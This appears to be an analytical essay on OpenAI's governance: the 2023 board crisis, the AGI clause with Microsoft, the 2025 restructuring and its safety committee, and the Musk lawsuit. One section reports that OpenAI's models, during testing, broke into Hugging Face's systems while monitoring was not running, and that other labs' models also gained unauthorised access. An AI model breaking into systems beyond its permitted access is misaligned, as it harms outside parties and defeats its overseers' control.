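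Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Brockman, who had returned with Altman, defended the company's record in a longer post and said OpenAI needed rigorous testing and careful thought at every step. The company moved the alignment work into its other research groups under John Schulman, another cofounder. This could have brought safety work closer to the models OpenAI was building, but it also meant no separate team had a claim on a stated amount of computing.

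Others left for different reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared AGI. Schulman went to Anthropic in August to concentrate on alignment, but said OpenAI had supported such work. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October because he wanted more independence. He said neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready.

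The milder statements should be read with some caution, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When this became public, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and would drop the terms. Leike's complaint and Fortune's report still agree on the most concrete point, the missing computing power. At the 2026 trial Sutskever said the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term".

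### Why the board lost

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it correctly enough for the dismissal to be valid, and no court or shareholder overruled the decision. The board reinstated him because nearly everyone who could build OpenAI's models was ready to leave, and Microsoft, which had enough money and computers for their work, had offered to hire them. If they had left, the directors would have kept control of a nonprofit with a name, some contracts and very few staff. Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

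The 2019 structure protected the directors from investors' votes but not from this kind of pressure, and it probably added to it. OpenAI paid its employees partly in shares, so they shared investors' interest in the company's value, and they were much harder to replace than investors. The document they signed put the mission first but did not oblige them to keep working there.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that directors who guard a company's mission can do too much, since they answer to nobody. Critics usually expect such directors to do too little, because the company needs investors and has to keep its staff happy, but Fried and Reiter see a danger in both directions. In their view, OpenAI's board nearly wiped out the investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted: Altman returned, most of the directors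 who had opposed him lost their seats, and safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

Critics are right that the board ended up weaker than if it had never acted. The danger to investors was real but brief, and OpenAI was worth about ten times as much by 2026. It is less clear that the dismissal drove out the safety researchers. Leike described a long disagreement about priorities, and a shortage of computing power could have pushed him out even if the board had not dismissed Altman. The usual criticism is also a good explanation of the second half of the week, when the directors yielded to the staff and to Microsoft.

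Perhaps the board failed because it never explained itself. Employees, many of whom admired Altman, were given a single sentence about candour. Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion, said he "never got clarity" about the reasons and called the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever blamed haste, inexperience and poor legal advice. Secrecy before the vote made sense if the directors expected Altman to block it, but it kept them from preparing Microsoft or the senior staff. Once he was gone, they had much less reason to stay silent, and they had 52 pages of material they could have used to explain their decision.

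If the board had explained the dismissal more fully, it would probably have gained some time and some allies, but this would not have removed Microsoft's job offer or rescued the share sale. Ignorance of the complaints was also not the only reason people sided with Altman. Murati signed the letter demanding his return even though she had supplied most of the evidence against him.

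## The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

After the failed dismissal, OpenAI's board still had the unusual power to decide that OpenAI had built AGI, which would exclude that system from Microsoft's licence. This arrangement, the AGI clause, began with Microsoft's first investment in 2019 and lasted in various forms until April 2026. The companies never published the contract, so outsiders know its terms from announcements, leaks and court documents.

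### Licensing everything short of AGI

OpenAI needed money for computing when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's announcement (2019) that building a product was the obvious way to raise it, but would have changed the laboratory's focus. OpenAI instead decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft could profit from technology developed before AGI, but OpenAI would decide what to do with AGI itself. This clause limited Microsoft's use of the technology, in addition to the cap on how much investors could earn from AGI.

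*How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. Little of that option remained by February 2026, when Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products.

OpenAI later said on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat asked in 2023 what it meant for six people to decide this for OpenAI and, in effect, for the world. The board also had more than one standard to choose from. The charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, while Brockman in 2019 described a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. If the board declared AGI under the charter's definition, Microsoft could dispute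 the decision by citing Brockman's description.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler calls the board's right to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI "a huge conflict of interest". The board was supposed to favour the public over Microsoft, so some bias was part of the design. But declaring AGI would also have helped OpenAI's own business, and its executives reportedly came to see the clause as a way to get a better contract. Carrying out that threat would have been awkward, because OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers and would have had to ask Microsoft for the machines to run an AGI that it was denying Microsoft.

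### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a more specific test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing the test. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) still quoted OpenAI's statement that the board would decide. Both accounts can be true if the board's job was to decide whether a system had passed the test.

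Court documents help to explain the figure. Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The $92 billion is the sum of its three profit caps. The University of Michigan, another early investor, targeted $2 billion on a stake of $20 million, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. The two targets total $94 billion, and other early investors probably account for most of the rest. The threshold seems to have measured what OpenAI might owe its investors, which has no particular connection to how capable an AI is.

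California Insider reported that the 20% annual increases were due to start in 2025. After four years of them, Microsoft's target would reach about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold rose with it, a system able to earn $150 billion would have counted as AGI before the increases but not after them.

In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, writing its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye". The reported test for AGI came close to this, because Microsoft would lose its claim to AGI only once OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full.

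### Can profit stand in for AGI?

Profit is easier to check than the charter's definition, because two companies that can't agree on what counts as "most economically valuable work" can still read a set of accounts. It is also some evidence of ability, since an AI that could do most people's jobs should be able to earn a great deal. But the test reportedly depended on what a system was *able* to earn, so unless OpenAI waited until it had the money, someone would have had to judge a forecast.

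A system can also earn $100 billion without being general. If OpenAI built an AI that only designed medicines, and the medicines brought in $12.5 billion of profit a year, it would have earned $100 billion after eight years.

The opposite case is an AI that does every desk job as well as a professional but makes OpenAI very little profit. If three rivals released equally good systems within months, and competition pushed prices down until OpenAI kept 2% of its sales as profit, it would make $1 billion a year on sales of $50 billion. At that rate, it would need a century to reach the threshold.

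Under the reported terms, the profit test could delay the recognition of AGI but could hardly bring it forward. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes the profit target as an addition to a definition much like the charter's. If that is right, the medicine designer fails the test because it isn't general. The desk worker fails either way, because the profit was a requirement. The test suited Microsoft but fit poorly with OpenAI's mission. If OpenAI sold AGI cheaply so that more people could benefit, it would earn less, and Microsoft's rights would last longer.

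OpenAI probably had little chance of passing the test in time. It was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029, and Microsoft (2025) described its rights as lasting until the contract ended in 2030. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public description of the clause. If the source was right, the board had already lost most of its power to withhold AGI.

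### An expert panel

The companies signed new terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI (2025) listed the main changes:

- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
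- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, but these were far above what leading models then needed.

OpenAI had now given up most of what the clause was for, because Microsoft could sell products built on an AGI for years. But models that OpenAI kept for internal use counted as research, so Microsoft would have lost its rights to an unreleased AGI once the panel had verified it.

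OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on AGI. OpenAI was reportedly paying roughly 20% of its revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. On OpenAI's sales in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $2 billion a quarter, so a panel's verdict on AGI could have been worth around $8 billion a year.

Neither company said who would choose the experts or what definition of AGI they would use. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* was more hopeful because there would be at least some outside check. The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which the 2019 terms could not. But it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could do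 nothing if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to announce it.

Both chief executives had already expressed doubts about the idea. Satya Nadella said in February 2025 that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", which is a decent argument for having a panel. Altman said that August that AGI was "not a super useful term". OpenAI had also written in March that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the experts would have had to put a date on something OpenAI considered gradual.

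### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed. They still didn't publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion test still applied after the October agreement.

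Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and $35 billion later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), citing The Information, had reported during the negotiations that the later payment could depend on a stock market listing or an AGI milestone. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, confirmed only that OpenAI had to meet "certain milestones". If the report was right, reaching AGI could bring OpenAI $35 billion from Amazon and end its payments to Microsoft.

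In an interview with CNBC (2026) that morning, Altman said AGI now seemed near, so OpenAI was not making new deals that would end when AGI arrived. An investor could accept such a condition fairly easily in 2019, when AGI might have been decades away. By 2026, the same condition could have meant paying billions for a year or two of access.

Two months later, the Microsoft deal also lost its AGI condition. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but OpenAI may license them to others and sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman said in September that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to the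 agreement. OpenAI did not say what had happened to the panel or to Microsoft's research rights.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are reportedly capped at $38 billion. At $8 billion a year, OpenAI would reach the cap in just under five years, around when the payments are due to end anyway. But its sales are growing quickly, so the cap will probably save it money. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence but no longer has to worry that a declaration of AGI will end its income early. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) describes Microsoft as now trying to prove it can reach superintelligence on its own.

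### Who gained from a declaration

| Terms | Effect of declaring AGI on OpenAI | Effect on Microsoft | What OpenAI had reason to say | What Microsoft had reason to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: the board decides | Keeps AGI for itself | Loses access to AGI | AGI is here, or close | AGI is far off |
| 2023: reported profit test | Keeps AGI, if the test is met | Loses access, but only when OpenAI could pay its full return | Our systems could earn $100 billion | That forecast is too optimistic |
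| October 2025: a panel verifies | Stops sharing revenue and keeps its research methods | Loses that income and the methods, but keeps models and products through 2032 | AGI is here, if the panel is likely to agree | The panel should set a high standard |
| February 2026: terms unchanged, Amazon invests | As in October, and perhaps $35 billion from Amazon | As in October | AGI is here, with more money at stake | The same as in October |
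| April 2026: payments independent of progress | No change in payments | No change in payments or in its licence through 2032 | Nothing, as far as this contract goes | Nothing, as far as this contract goes |

OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI, and Microsoft might have gained if it did. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's goodwill as well as its computers, and Fortune suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might avoid the word AGI so as not to frighten people. A credible declaration might have raised the value of Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion in October 2025, by more than the income Microsoft would have lost. OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force. The clause was useful mainly in negotiations, and in October 2025 Microsoft obtained much better protection against a declaration.

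### What was lost, and the case for losing it

OpenAI's 2019 clause is the only known contract term that would have taken rights away from an outside investor because a company had reached AGI. DeepMind's agreement with Google had a similar aim, but Google owned DeepMind. Under the clause, OpenAI's directors could have kept their most powerful system from Microsoft simply by recognising it as AGI, but they can no longer do so.

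There is still a good case for dropping the clause. Governments and the public need honest information about whether a company has reached AGI. While the clause applied, OpenAI stood to gain by exaggerating its models' abilities and Microsoft by playing them down, so outsiders had reason to distrust both. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a legal dispute almost inevitable, given the secret terms and huge sums. The outcome would have depended on a confidential definition, perhaps one based on profit, and the public might have learned very little about the AI.

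The companies could also have reduced the bias by publishing the definition and letting someone else appoint the panel. This would have been worth doing under the 2019 terms, when the verdict determined who controlled AGI. It would have been worth much less by April 2026, because Microsoft already had rights to models built after AGI and the verdict mostly determined who got the money. The public lost more when OpenAI extended Microsoft's licence to those models in October 2025 than when the clause ended.

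Amazon's reported condition could still give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI, unless OpenAI lists on the stock market first and gets the money that way. But OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether it has reached AGI, so its suggestion in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived was less suspect than it would have been a year earlier. The claim was also easier to make, because no panel had to agree.

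## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and how its safeguards have worked

OpenAI dropped its profit cap less than two years after the failed dismissal of November 2023. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company with uncapped profits, as Gioino reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. She and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in 2025 it agreed. Neither objected to the revised plan, which took effect that October.

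### What changed in October 2025

The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Investors' returns are no longer capped.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money from the restructuring depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received only 2% of profits until outside investors had collected $261 billion. Suppose investors took the other 98% until then and the nonprofit took everything afterwards.

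| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 terms | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $353 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| $1 trillion | $739 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,739 billion | $1,300 billion |

The real break-even point was probably higher, because Microsoft's last cap was due to rise each year and later investors had claims too. But the nonprofit gave up most of its share of the extreme profits that the cap was meant for, in return for more money if OpenAI is merely very successful. The nonprofit can also sell shares and spend the money now. New investors have since diluted its stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, estimates that it may have fallen to about 22%.

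Two other campaigners, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), doubt that the nonprofit got a fair price and complain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed it. Delaware did hire an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, but the state's announcement gives no figure for what the nonprofit gave up.

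The nonprofit controls the company through a separate class of shares, called Class N, which gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit would keep this power even if it sold its 26% stake in ordinary shares. Gioino therefore confuses ownership with voting power when he states that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control".

As the holder of Class N stock, the nonprofit must also approve certain decisions in writing, including any change to the company's mission, a sale of the company, and the issue of most new shares that would carry votes for directors. It can remove directors, but Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that it is not the only one with this right. If someone else removed a director, the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

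### What the attorneys general obtained

The conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. These are the most important:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the nonprofit's board, with a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
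- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors had to be off the company's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
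- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance its purpose against shareholders' returns. In the earlier example, a firm released a risky model because a 60-day delay would have cost it $3 billion. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $3 billion and consider only whether the delay served humanity, which it did in that example.

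The rule has two weak points. First, OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. A decision to train a larger model or sign a military contract might or might not count, and if it doesn't, directors may weigh profit as usual. Second, the mission leaves room for commercial arguments. OpenAI has long held that it needs revenue to buy computers and needs computers to make AGI go well. A director who believes this can favour an early release because the revenue would fund the mission, without appealing to shareholders' interests.

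The nonprofit's new wealth makes that argument more tempting, because the directors who decide whether to hold back a model are also responsible for a charity whose budget depends on OpenAI's share price. At the end of 2025, the charity held $140.2 billion of OpenAI's equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the charity would lose about $7 billion on its equity alone, far more than the $41 million it gave away in 2025 or the $1 billion it said in March 2026 that it planned to spend over the following year.

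### The word "safely"

OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission or main activities each year on its tax return. The tax authority can use this description to judge whether the organisation should remain tax-exempt, as Willison explains in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). OpenAI's return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, has a much shorter description than earlier returns.

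| Tax years | Stated aim | Wording on safety | Wording on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy "safe AI technology" | The same |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely", as well as "safe AI technology" | The same |
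| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | None |

Gioino writes that every earlier filing included the word "safely". Of the earlier filings she quotes, only those for 2022 and 2023 contain it, although the others also mention safe AI in some form.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, believes it shows that OpenAI is putting profit above safety. He argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. In an article for The Fletcher School, he adds that the board of a public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh the public's interests. OpenAI says "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

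The new wording is almost the same as the mission statement OpenAI's charter has used since 2018. The attorneys general also put safety into the agreement explicitly, so a court could rely on more than one line of a tax return. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

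Ebrahim still has a point about risky decisions that could turn out well. Directors could defend a decision that carried a 1% chance of catastrophe by arguing that humanity would probably benefit overall, but it would be harder to argue that humanity would benefit *safely*. When OpenAI removed "safely", it also removed the phrase about financial return. That phrase attracted less attention, but it was the only one in the tax filings that dealt directly with commercial pressure.

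### The committee's record

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Sam Altman among its members (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. The best available evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 12 May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted.

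Kolter's sworn testimony is evidence that the committee can slow OpenAI down. But it is not clear which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether they came before the restructuring. The length matters because a company might readily accept a delay of a few days but fight one of three months.

Not For Private Gain published an audit of the restructuring terms in September 2026. Its writers, from the campaign groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, went through 20 commitments:

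| Their verdict | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control, the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's right of approval, meetings with the attorney general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, resources for the nonprofit, independent directors |
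| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Board committees, the second nonprofit-only director, the annual report |

Even these critics found no outright breach, but they could only presume compliance with eight of the terms because OpenAI had published so little about them. For example, the contract that sets out the SSC's right of approval is secret.

Their most serious complaint is that the two boards overlap. When they wrote, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, so these nine would have been judging themselves. The advantage of the overlap is that the nonprofit's directors know what the company is doing. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they had not been kept informed. But people who approved a product launch as company directors are unlikely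 to condemn it as nonprofit directors.

Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to the audit. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo own shares. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies.

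The committee's members are part-time directors, and the audit found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit's board could fix this fairly easily, since it makes the final decision on what resources the company must provide. The board may have arranged help privately, but if the committee relies on the company's staff for information, it will mostly learn what those staff think it needs to know.

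### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

The important question about the new structure is who made the decisions beforehand. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". After another problem in early July, they made a repair and resumed the tests within days. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models it used internally, but one of its main monitoring systems did not run on these tests. The company took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and only did so after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

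Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, and these models had not been released. The memorandum also lets the committee oversee model development, but it can do so only if someone tells it what is happening. The duty to consider only the mission applies to directors and the committee, so it does little good when risky decisions never reach them. Employees seem to have made the decisions in June and July, possibly without any director knowing.

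The audit treats the incident as possible evidence that OpenAI put other interests ahead of safety. The incident could equally have been a mistake by people who cared about safety but misjudged the danger. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though the audit rates OpenAI's case as the worst. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation. That is a proper role for the committee after the event, but a part-time committee investigating a technical failure depends heavily on the engineers who were involved.

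In August, attorneys general from several states questioned OpenAI about the incident in a letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents.

### The Preparedness Framework and the August pause

OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which safeguards a model needs before release, based on its dangerous abilities. The highest level of danger is "critical". OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but last updated it in April 2025. That was before the restructuring, so the framework does not mention the SSC's power to stop a release.

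The framework also has no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI planned to write them before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company concluded that its new model, Astra, might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced stricter security requirements and said that a significant number of training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met the requirements. It also promised to update the framework. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, and by early September it planned to release Astra "soon".

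The critics object that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should already have written down. They are right about the order of events, and the framework leaves out the most dangerous case, where it is most needed. But OpenAI paused expensive work on its most important product while its rivals kept going, and commercial pressure alone would have pushed it to continue. It is unclear whether the SSC asked for the pause or approved the restart, so the episode is better evidence of caution among OpenAI's managers than of control by the nonprofit.

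In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's AI safety law. According to the audit, it is weaker than the older one in several ways:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
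| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Internal safety advisers | They judge the dangers and the safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |

The difference matters because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, while OpenAI can change the Preparedness Framework as it likes. A cautious lawyer would keep the enforceable document short, so the weaker wording does not prove that OpenAI intends to do less. The maximum fine is small, at $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of sales, OpenAI took in that much in about 13 minutes.

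*OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since its 2025 restructuring, but one of the four is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, before the restructuring. The report's claim that OpenAI closed the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident is more troubling, because the team's name suggests it did the work that was missing.

### OpenAI's answer and the second director

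OpenAI has rejected this kind of criticism before. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta responding to an earlier petition, OpenAI (2025) said it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. Since the audit, it has done some of what the critics wanted.

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Until 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He later founded an alignment research organisation and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He will attend meetings of the company's board without a vote, so he counts as the second nonprofit-only director. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

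*OpenAI Report Card* calls Paul Christiano's appointment to the board a last-minute step that met only the bare minimum. The appointment came nearly seven weeks before the deadline, so it was hardly last-minute, but the second criticism is fair because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The choice of person may matter more. Christiano has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). OpenAI would not have picked him if it wanted a quiet committee. His expertise lets him ask much better questions, but he cannot outvote nine colleagues and still needs staff to find the answers.

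In November OpenAI also began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This could partly make up for the SSC's lack of staff if the assessors report to the committee as well as to managers.

OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission by early September, and it seems not to have done so by early December, more than a month after the anniversary of the deal. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI could argue about when the first is due. The report would be the public's main chance to learn how often the SSC had intervened.

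### The planned share offering

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). Later that month, Altman was reportedly willing to wait until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). In August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

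A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because new shareholders would buy ordinary shares, not Class N stock. But the nonprofit's board can choose to give up its Class N shares, and underwriters or large investors might ask it to weaken their powers. It would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to either change. The memorandum gives the attorney general no explicit veto, so the notice mainly provides time to go to court. The audit asks OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will remain in force after the offering.

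Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, want the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses all the risks of its structure. They warn investors that a charity with a duty to humanity will control their company and could put its mission ahead of their returns. Other critics worry that the charity will never put its mission first. The nonprofit's legal powers are strong enough to concern an investor, but as far as outsiders can tell, it has used them little so far.

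If OpenAI files to go public, its S-1 should help settle this. The company would have to explain to investors how the nonprofit might overrule it, and it might have to publish contracts that are still secret. Public shareholders would also add to the pressure, because a delay that now upsets a few large investors would affect the share price by the next morning.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's 2024 lawsuit could have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached it by turning a research charity into a business and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and direct the damages to a charity. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against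 OpenAI*, puts the damages sought at $150 billion, while The Decoder (2026) gives $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

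The jury first considered whether Musk had sued in time, and its answer meant it never had to decide whether the founders' promises had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, stress that the verdict concerns when a court can hear a complaint, not whether the complaint was right.

Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may struggle, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported this one. Even if he won, the appeals court would probably rule only on the time limit, and the question of the mission would still need a trial.

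The lawsuit was still useful to people who care about the mission, because without it the public would not have Kolter's testimony about the delayed models or Taylor's description of the nonprofit as a grantmaker. But a private lawsuit is an unreliable way to enforce a charitable purpose, since it depends on a donor who can afford years of litigation and sues in time. Musk also owns a competitor, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

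### Who can enforce the mission

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Take disputes under the memorandum to a San Francisco court and supervise the charity's assets | Relies largely on information from OpenAI |
| Delaware's attorney general | Act for the charity's beneficiaries, meaning all of humanity | The same |
| The nonprofit's board | Replace the company's directors and refuse consent to major changes | Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
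| The SSC | Require safeguards or halt a release | Part-time members and no known staff of its own |
| The company's shareholders | Sue if directors fail to balance the public purpose against profit | Need a sizeable stake, and usually want higher returns |
| The tax authority | Withdraw the nonprofit's tax exemption | Would hurt the charity more than the company |

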